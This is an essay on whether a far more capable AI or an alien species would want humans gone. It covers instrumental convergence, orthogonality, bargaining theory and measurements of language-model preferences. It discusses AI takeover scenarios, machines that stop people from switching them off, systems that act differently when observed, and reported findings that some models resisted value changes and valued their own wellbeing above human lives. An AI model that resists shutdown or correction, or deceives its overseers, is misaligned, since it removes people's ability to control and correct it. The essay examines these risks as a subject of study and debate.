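# Would AI systems or aliens want humans gone? Conflicts of interest between humans and other minds

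## What does it mean for humans and other minds to have conflicting interests?

Two parties have conflicting interests when an outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. Humans often have such conflicts with each other, mostly without bloodshed, and with other animals, usually on terms that humans set. Conflicts with an artificial intelligence (AI) or a species from another planet are less familiar, and the other party may be stronger than humans. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have written about these conflicts, but they do not always mean the same thing by "want", "interest" or "inferior". Parties with conflicting interests need not be hostile. Whether either side would act on the conflict, or go as far as removing the other, depends on what each side wants, what it expects of the other and what it could get peacefully.

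The worry is older than computers. The book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that the English writer Samuel Butler obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, arguing that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". The letter is partly a joke, and touches on courtship between steam engines. Butler described machines that would feel no jealousy or avarice and would treat humans kindly, but he still called on his readers to destroy every machine. Karel Capek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", added an uprising, which Butler's letter lacked. Around 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler and said he expected thinking machines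 to take control at some stage. Much present-day writing describes the danger without an uprising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI might cause a catastrophe, holds that neither intelligence nor agency requires consciousness, and that harm can occur without malice.

### Agents and sentient beings

An agent is a system that acts as if it pursues goals, whether or not it feels anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than humans at nearly every task, would probably kill everyone. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that a machine "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers the world toward that outcome and adapts to obstacles.

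*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a simulated town called Smallville, which researchers populated with language agents. These are programs that combine a language model, which produces text, with files that store memories, goals and plans. One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into the plan. If we don't attribute that goal to the agent, there is little to connect its many conversations.

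A sceptic may reply that this is a manner of speaking. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The doubt is fair for a simple device like a thermometer, since crediting it with beliefs explains little. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that philosophers in the tradition of Daniel Dennett think it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The party planner passes that test, unlike the thermometer. This seems to be enough for questions of conflict, since a chess program can beat a player whether or not it really wants to win. Similarly, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think humans could plausibly know that an advanced alien species had beliefs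 and desires while remaining unsure whether it was conscious.

A sentient being, meaning one with experiences that can be good or bad for it, can be harmed without opposing anyone. Apes, for example, had no plans that stood in humanity's way, but Colin McGinn notes in *Apes, Humans, Aliens, Vampires and Robots* (1993) that humans have used them in experiments, shut them in zoos and killed them for sport. He thinks apes would have been better off if humans had never evolved.

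Feelings could still affect how a conflict goes. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues for AI that is provably non-conscious, partly because such a system would have no self-centred moral reason to refuse a shutdown. But an AI could resist without any concern for itself. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine will fail at its objective if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one will take steps to prevent that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends the point to deception, since an unconscious system could behave one way under observation and another way outside it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) raises a danger specific to conscious AIs, that they might retaliate for maltreatment.

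A being's goals can also differ from its welfare. Its goals are what it acts to bring about, and its welfare is what is good for it for its own sake. A smoker may want another cigarette, for example, even though it would be bad for him. Philosophers dispute how far the two can differ. Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so on their view an agent that feels nothing has no welfare. If welfare instead consists in getting what one desires, an unfeeling agent with real desires might have some, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents like those in Smallville already do. According to the survey of views in *Artificial Persons* (2026), several other philosophers also allow for welfare or moral standing without consciousness. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) also lists opponents, including Fanciullo, who disputes the extension of leading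 welfare theories to current language agents, and Veit, who defends a sentience requirement. Whether an AI system has welfare affects what humans would owe it, but even a system without welfare could have goals that conflict with what humans want.

### Three kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict of interest is rivalry over resources, in which two parties want the same land, energy or water and there is too little for both. Neither needs to have any opinion of the other. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have similar subgoals, such as survival and acquiring resources, so this rivalry could arise between minds that have nothing else in common. A larger supply or a division acceptable to both would ease it.

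Mutual threat is different because it can arise even when neither side wants anything the other has. People can switch a machine off, and a capable enough machine might be able to stop them by force. Each side then has some reason to act first, and offering either side more land or energy would not remove it. Both might lose that reason if they could check each other's intentions or make an attack impossible.

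The parties may also disagree about what should exist. For example, some people may want wolves back in a valley while others want them kept out, and compensation for lost sheep may not end the dispute. A mind that valued an untouched planet, or a planet full of minds like itself, would have the same kind of conflict with humans. Splitting the territory would resolve it only if each side could tolerate what the other did with its share.

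### Four motives for removing humans

A mind powerful enough to remove humans would still need a reason to do it, unless it did so by accident. Writers on the subject repeatedly cite contempt, indifference, fear and moral judgement. When applied to an agent that feels nothing, these words refer only to its reason for acting.

Contempt is the view that humans are not worth keeping. In Capek's play the robots wipe out mankind and spare a single man, Alquist, because he was a worker. (They chose badly. The formula for making robots is lost, and the company's physicist was the man they needed.)

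An indifferent mind does not consider humans at all. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spreads new technology and infrastructure across the planet and kills everyone as a side effect.

In McGinn's retelling of the *Terminator* films, a computer network in charge of nuclear weapons becomes self-conscious and makes war on humans out of fear, because it expects them to destroy it. Someone can fear an enemy without having a low opinion of it. In Butler's letter, a human fears machines that he thinks will be his superiors.

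Moral judgement is the strangest of the four. Roman Yampolskiy's *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017) describes a superintelligence that becomes a negative utilitarian, holding that reducing suffering is what matters, and an anti-natalist, holding that it is wrong to bring new beings into existence. To end suffering, it kills all living things, destroys every other AI and finally destroys itself. It acts out of concern for its victims' suffering rather than contempt for them, and it gains neither resources nor safety because it does not survive.

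People would die in all four cases, but the chances of preventing this differ. A frightened mind has a reason to stop once humans can no longer hurt it, and an indifferent one may leave them alone if doing so doesn't hinder its goals. Meeting these conditions would not satisfy Yampolskiy's superintelligence.

### Three senses of "inferior"

Contempt for humans tends to come with the claim that they are inferior, which can mean that they are less able, less useful, or lower in moral status. A being's moral status is how much its interests count and how strongly it is protected against being sacrificed for others.

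Chimpanzees are "less able" than humans only in a rough sense. Russell notes that they probably have better short-term memory than humans, including for sequences of digits, but their survival still depends on humans allowing it.

Being less able does not make someone less useful. Butler expected humans to become "the inferior race", with less power and self-control than the machines, but in his letter the machines still depend on them entirely. Humans feed and repair the machines and build new ones, and if mankind died out the machines would be as badly off or worse. People can also stop being useful without becoming less able. By the time the robots of *R.U.R.* revolt, mechanised industry has already made mankind superfluous, much as a power loom makes a hand weaver superfluous without reducing her skill.

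Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that greater ability does not give anyone greater rights. He was replying to Henri Grégoire, a French churchman who had sent him a book on the literature of Black writers. Whatever Black people's degree of talent, Jefferson wrote, "it is no measure of their rights", and Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of anyone else's person or property. Jefferson did not live by this principle, since he held people in slavery until he died, but it is now common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* reports that most people grant the highest moral status to infants and to adults with severe cognitive impairments. It also cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who lists intelligence among the factors that people think don't affect how wrong it is to kill a being with that status.

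Common sense may be less well supported than it looks. The same entry concludes that no existing theory fully explains why all these humans have the highest status and most animals lack it. Some philosophers tie moral status to particular mental capacities, and on their views a big enough difference in the right capacity might matter, but that extra premise needs its own defence. Lower status also doesn't imply lower ability. If moral status requires feeling, a program could outdo every living mathematician and still have no moral status.

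Usefulness is the easiest quality to separate from status. A dairy cow is more useful to a farmer than his newborn daughter is, but nobody concludes that the cow has higher status.

### Two neighbours and a well

Whether a clash of interests turns into a fight depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of these situations. Suppose Ana and Ben share a well, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to ration water or pump as much as possible. The table gives their payoffs, Ana's first. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a payoff as a number reflecting how desirable an outcome is to a player, "for whatever reason". The numbers in the table come from its opening example.

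| | Ben rations | Ben pumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana rations** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana pumps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben rations, Ana gets 2 by rationing and 3 by pumping. If Ben pumps, she gets 0 by rationing and 1 by pumping. Pumping is better for her whatever he does, which makes it her dominant strategy. The same is true for Ben. So both pump and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 2 if both had rationed. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

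The outcome in which both pump is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own move. If Ana switched to rationing while Ben kept pumping, her payoff would drop from 1 to 0. A game can have a Nash equilibrium even if neither player has a dominant strategy. Suppose the village fines anyone who pumps while the other rations, so that the 3s in the table become 1s. Each neighbour now does best by matching the other's move. It is an equilibrium for both to ration, and also for both to pump, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

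Ana and Ben don't have to be selfish, or even people, for this analysis to apply. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, stresses that payoffs represent whatever the players would choose, so the theory also covers altruistic and spiteful players. Some biologists apply game theory to variants of a gene, using the expected number of offspring as the payoff. The same payoff table could also describe two automatic pumps. The four motives fit the theory too. If Ana despised Ben, her payoffs might rise when his field dried out, and if she were indifferent to him, his harvest would not affect them. If she believed it was morally wrong for anyone to use the well, closing it would give her the highest payoff. Fear can change her estimate of what Ben is about to do without changing her payoffs.

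We now assume that the two neighbours can agree on any division of water worth 4 in total, and that both will keep the bargain. If the talks fail, both pump and get 1 each. That pair of payoffs is the disagreement point, and neither neighbour has reason to accept less than it gives. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If Ana gets *a* and Ben gets *b*, that product is (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1). Since *a* + *b* = 4, it is largest when each gets 2.

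Then Ana buys a deeper pump. If talks fail now, she gets 2 and Ben gets nothing. The product becomes (*a* − 2) × *b*, which is largest when Ana gets 3 and Ben gets 1. The well holds as much water as before and Ben is just as thirsty, but his share has halved because he would do worse in a fight. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics built a theory of bargaining on this idea, in which the agreement depends on how open conflict would turn out. If Ana's pump were so good that a fight would give her all 4, no division could give her more, and she would have no selfish reason to bargain with Ben.

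## Would a far more capable mind want humans gone?

With her best pump, Ana could take the whole well and had nothing to gain from a bargain. A mind far more capable than humanity could be in the same position, but it would still need a reason to take everything. The best-known argument that it would have one assumes that it would be indifferent to humans rather than contemptuous of them.

### The argument from indifference

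Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The mind has an open-ended goal, meaning one that it could always serve a little better.
2. Extra resources and extra safety would help it do that.
3. Humans take up resources that the mind could use, and they may be able to threaten it.
4. The mind doesn't value human survival enough to give up those resources or live with the threat.
5. It can remove humans without much cost or risk to itself.

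A mind that met all five conditions would remove humans much as a builder drains a pond, without any grudge against the frogs.

The claim about resources and safety goes back at least to *The basic AI drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. He argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and expected them "unless explicitly counteracted", which left open the possibility that designers could counteract them.

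In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. He expects many agents to share the instrumental goals of self-preservation, keeping their final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources, because these would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with much else they want.

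Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can give an AI reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI has no reason to stop unless it has something better to do. An AI that cared only about one small region of space could use matter from elsewhere to defend that region, or to build computers that work out the best way to arrange it. Expansion might also take little effort, because one successfully launched probe that copies itself could eventually spread across a large part of the observable universe. Bostrom allows that an agent without such technology, or with rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile.

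In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason why someone would build a mind with an open-ended goal. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks that training on hard problems makes a system tenacious. His example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings but fights for every pawn as part of its search for a win. He also argues that a lazy mind might not stay harmless, since building an energetic helper could be the laziest way to get something done. The commercial reason is a good one, but being tenacious within a task is different from having an open-ended goal, and Stockfish's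 task ends with the game.

Bostrom notes briefly that humans might be threats to a far more capable mind and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". The land, water and energy that people use would probably matter more to such a mind than the matter in their bodies, and the main threat would be that people might switch it off or build a rival. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with humans as long as it expects to calculate more digits that way, but its behaviour changes at once if it comes to expect more digits from destroying them.

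Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest current version of the argument. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that if people rush into creating smarter-than-human AI, the most likely outcome is that it consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end and wipes out humanity in the process. They add that their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't express complete certainty. *Book Review*, a mostly sympathetic account, says their claim applies if someone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. That reviewer would add "probably" before "dies". A reviewer for Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from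 those its makers intended) would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

### Is there a drive to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear a takeover wrongly assume that any intelligent being would seek power as primates do. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which is not the same as wanting something. Humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced their brains, so a machine with a different history need not want to do either.

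The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans are also intelligent and live mostly alone. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

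*The Selfish Machine* questions the popular analogy that humans might one day live at the mercy of AI, as gorillas live at the mercy of humans despite being stronger. Natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and two equally smart minds without that history could have completely different aims, or could do nothing. The website Human Progress makes the same argument, describes AI as domesticated, and warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled competition. So this reassurance depends on how people go on building AI, and it would weaken if systems that grabbed more computing power left more copies of themselves.

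Pinker, LeCun and Zador seem to be right that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate, and Bostrom agrees. He expects an evolved alien to have some familiar motives, perhaps concerning food, injury, offspring or reputation, but says an AI need not care about any of these for their own sake. However, none of the five premises includes a drive to dominate, so arguing against one doesn't refute any of them.

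*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which Stuart Russell pressed this point on LeCun. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the person will stop it with probability *p*. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better for any *p* above zero, however small. Russell's example gives the robot no hatred, wish for power or survival instinct.

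Zador questioned whether pressing is optimal, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun objected that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. The same model can include both objections. Let *q* be the probability that retaliation stops the robot, and let *L* be the penalty its designers attach to harming anyone. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − *q* − *L*, so the robot presses it only if *p* is greater than *q* + *L*. With a 1% risk of shutdown and a penalty equal to half the value of the coffee, the robot leaves the person alone even if retaliation is impossible.

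A more capable robot could bring *q* close to zero, and the outcome would then depend entirely on the penalty. LeCun thought designers would include the right safeguards and correct any that failed. He mentioned that Facebook, his employer at the time, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the same case supported his side, because a large company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Facebook's software did not try to prevent the correction, but the worry is that a superintelligence would. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, concluded that the dispute was mainly about whether people can handle misaligned values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, but that Russell was not, given the stakes.

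Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot wouldn't have to kill anyone to protect itself, because it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off should also be avoided. He is right, but people could survive that outcome. Fear of shutdown gives a mind reason to disarm humans, and killing them is only one way to do that. Unless guarding humans takes a lot of effort, the reason to remove them altogether would have to be competition for resources.

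Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both want developers to build care for humans into it. LeCun expects humans to stay in charge. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses a future in which AI systems are better than scientists at research, and in it LeCun says that "we will still be their boss". He does not think this will happen by itself. He wants designers to hardwire subservience to humans and empathy into AI, along with simple rules such as not running people over (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, 2025). Hinton is more worried because he expects AI to seek more control, and he wants companies to give it something like a mother's concern for her child (Rogelberg, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal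 instincts'*, 2025).

Pinker has a separate objection to stories in which an AI floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls them self-refuting. The humans in them are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to hand it the world untested, and the machine can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. This works against stories about misunderstanding. It doesn't work against a machine that understands exactly what people meant and has no goal of doing it, as a tax lawyer may understand what a legislature intended and still look for the loophole. (Pinker also observed that the AI systems of 2019 could do only narrow tasks, which is no longer true.)

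### How much do goals converge?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could want anything, and asks whether we could still predict that it would seek survival and resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Her desires assign a number to every "world", meaning every way things might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more. Gallow treats these numbers as random. He expects no world to satisfy her more than any other, he thinks a number is as likely to lie a given distance above the average as below it, and he assumes that knowing her number for one world would not help him predict the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of her numbers weighted by how likely each world is if she performs that act.

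Suppose Sia can either seize a power station or leave it alone. If we know only that her desires are random, we should think each option is equally likely to be the better one for her.

Once there are three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, if the values she assigns to outcomes follow a bell curve. This is because averaging over outcomes pulls an act's value towards the middle, and the best of several options usually comes from the extremes. Our uncertainty about how much she will value an act is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for an act that is certain to lead to one world, and √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, for an act with an even chance of leading to either of two worlds.

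Gallow finds two other biases. One favours choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. If there are five prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she will usually wait. The other bias favours keeping her current desires. Suppose she can keep them and later pick freely between *a* and *b*, or swap them for desires that will make her pick *a*. Because she might like or dislike the swap itself, she has three outcomes to compare: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with the new ones. Swapping is best only if she prefers the third outcome to both of the others. If the values she gives the three outcomes all come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three.

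Preferring options that lead to more choices can even endanger Sia's survival. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random and she makes a plan and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger, because roulette leads to more choices. Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the money. He concludes that instrumental convergence supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

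Another critic, Nate Sharadin, thinks the argument has a gap at an earlier step. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), he argues that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account he examines supports the dangerous conclusion.

Gallow's mathematics is a strong argument against the claim that almost every conceivable desire leads to a grab for resources. But most of the desires in his model are very strange. Sia, the agent in the model, may love one exact history of the universe and hate another that differs from it by a single pebble, and extra energy is of no general use to an agent with such desires. Companies deliberately train AI to pursue more ordinary goals, such as earning money, winning contracts or curing diseases, and more computing power helps with all of these. Some ordinary goals,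 however, give no reason to hoard anything. Gallow's example is an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, for which any detour would be irrational. The danger therefore depends on which goals real training produces, and Gallow himself calls for empirical work on that question.

### What would it cost to spare Earth?

Even a mind that wanted more resources might leave humans alone if it gave up almost nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky reports that "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who favour faster technological progress, commonly claim that superintelligences will have no use for Earth because the solar system is so big.

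The cost in sunlight is easy to calculate. By the time the Sun's light has travelled a distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*². The share that reaches Earth is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*².

Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of a $50,000 annual income is about two thousandths of a cent.

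Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic, and his reply is that a small cost is still a cost. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a shell of energy collectors. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a hole in the shell and do without the light that passes through. Bernard Arnault, whose fortune Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, could give up the same share of it for $77, but he won't send anyone $77 just because he is rich. He would have to want to. Nor would it help much if he gave away $77 at random, since he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things, and there are far more things than that to spend it on. (Whether humans could pay for the sunlight by trading is a separate question.)

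This refutes the claim that size alone protects us. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of the essay, agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligences that don't care about humans won't spare the sunlight. But they might care slightly. Suppose a mind values the Sun's total output at 1 and humanity's survival at *w*. If it values each unit of sunlight equally, it will leave Earth its sunlight whenever *w* is greater than 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such a mind would spare us even if it cared about its own projects two billion times as much as it cared about humanity.

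It could also do this with less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 500 trillion times as much. Growing food would take much more power, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

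Yudkowsky asks why anyone who knew how to make an AI care about humans would need the solar system to be large. In a larger solar system, sparing humans takes a smaller share of the AI's resources, so the AI doesn't need to care as much. If sparing them took half of those resources, only an AI devoted to humans would do it. At one part in two billion, traces of kindness left over from training might be enough. These traces seem more likely to concern humans than Arnault's random spending is to reach any particular person, because humans write the training material and choose what to reward.

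But a superintelligence that spared humans could give up more than sunlight. A new one would probably start on Earth, where the nearest metal, water and power stations are, and waiting to get them from elsewhere would slow it down. Humans might also build a second superintelligence. If leaving them free carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing half the Sun's output to a rival, the expected loss would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ of that output, about a thousand times the loss from giving up the sunlight. Taking away humans' computer factories would reduce that risk without killing anyone, but it would leave them with much less freedom. The mind would also have to care about human welfare itself, because one with a slight fondness for something that merely resembles it might preserve that instead of humans. Pinker's list of AI horror stories, for example, includes a machine that is supposed to make people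 happy and fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

### Does intelligence bring kindness?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This challenges many people's hope that a mind wise enough to reshape the solar system would also be wise enough to be good. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something is very close to this thesis, though he uses it to reassure people and Bostrom uses it to warn them.

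Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Some of them expect a superintelligence to discover these truths, as it would mathematical ones, and to act on them. This would protect humans only if there are moral truths, a superintelligence comes to know them, knowing them moves it to act, and they imply that humans should be allowed to live. Someone can accept the first two conditions and doubt the third, since a swindler may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. The fourth is also doubtful, because a benevolent mind might conclude that the world would be better without humans.

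Bostrom's thesis draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. But Bostrom says the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. If moral beliefs do motivate, a mind might still have a desire strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming moral beliefs, or work in such an alien way that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

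Bostrom's argument depends largely on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. A realist may object that anything worth calling a superintelligence would also grasp what it has reason to want. That may be the right way to use the word, but a machine that could outplan every government would be just as dangerous if it were not truly rational.

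The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely, though people sometimes read more into it. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a machine that only wanted digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That is less obvious for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and only evidence about how they behave can settle it.

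Bostrom thinks a mind with a bad goal would have a reason to keep that goal even as it learned more. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi can expect fewer digits if it later comes to want something else, so it should resist the change. Gallow's result about keeping one's desires gives this some support. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that failing to take the means to one's goal is irrational, but that an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. If they are right, instrumental rationality doesn't require a mind to protect its goals. A mind with a bad goal could then change, though it might become either kinder or less kind.

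### Mercy out of prudence

A mind without any kindness might still spare humans for its own sake. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a "meta-golden rule": treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Under this rule, a superintelligence should be merciful to humans, who would be its inferiors. As a principle of fairness, the rule works only on a mind that already cares about fairness. A selfish mind would have a reason to follow it only if it thinks that it has superiors, or may meet some, and if the way it treats humans is connected with the way those superiors will treat it.

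In the simplest case, a stronger mind is watching. Another superintelligence might, for example, prefer to deal with a mind that has shown restraint. Bostrom says the possible existence of other powerful minds complicates his argument in ways nobody yet fully understands.

A superintelligence might have a reason to follow Good's rule even if nobody is watching. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Bostrom notes that an agent following this theory might treat its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do, and could become altruistic towards them as a result. A superintelligence that spares humans would then gain some evidence that minds like it spare the weak, and so some hope that a stronger mind would spare it. That hope depends on how closely the stronger mind resembles it, and a far more capable mind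 might reason in a completely different way, just as the superintelligence may reason differently from us.

The watcher might also be running the whole world as a computer simulation. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence may assign a significant probability to this, and that the effect on its behaviour would depend on which kind of simulation it thinks is most likely. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *a* that someone is testing it and will reward mercy, and a probability *b* that someone will reward ruthlessness equally well. If the reward is worth as much to it as the Sun's whole output, and sparing humans means giving up only the sunlight that reaches Earth, mercy is the better choice when *a* − *b* is greater than 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in two billion. But the mind would need some reason to think that *a* is the larger number. People who run simulations might want to see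 how a cautious mind behaves, or a cruel one, or they might be studying something unrelated to its behaviour, such as the weather.

These reasons also last only as long as the mind is uncertain. A mind that spared humans only because something might be watching would have no reason to keep sparing them once it was sure nothing was watching. Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental reasons to keep an AI safe, because its behavior will change when its situation changes.

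## Do today's AI systems value humans less than themselves?

The argument from indifference depends on which goals training actually produces, which only evidence can settle. Nobody can study a superintelligence yet, but researchers can study large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents. These models learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and companies then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. Researchers have asked the models to choose between human and AI interests, compared their taste in prose with people's, and recorded what they do when they work alone.

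### Trading lives against AI interests

The most alarming measurements come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which one each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and fitted scores to the answers. Each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

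Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model picks the higher-scoring outcome 76% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better, and their choices rarely ran in a circle, with *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. For the largest models, the chance of such a circle among three outcomes was below 1%.

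Scores like these can also give exchange rates between goods. The researchers fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the scores for *N* units of a good, such as lives saved in one country. If two goods have the same *a*, then *N* units of the first are worth *M* units of the second when ln(*N*/*M*) = (*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the goods were years of healthy life for particular individuals, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. Because of the logarithm, such rates are very sensitive to the gap between the two *b*s. Halving that gap turns a rate of ten lives to one into about three to one.

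Mazeika and colleagues call GPT-4o selfish, but selfishness is different from hostility. In the same study, larger models were generally more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. They were also less willing to accept future changes to their values. That looks more like self-protection, but the researchers did not conclude that present models actively resist such changes.

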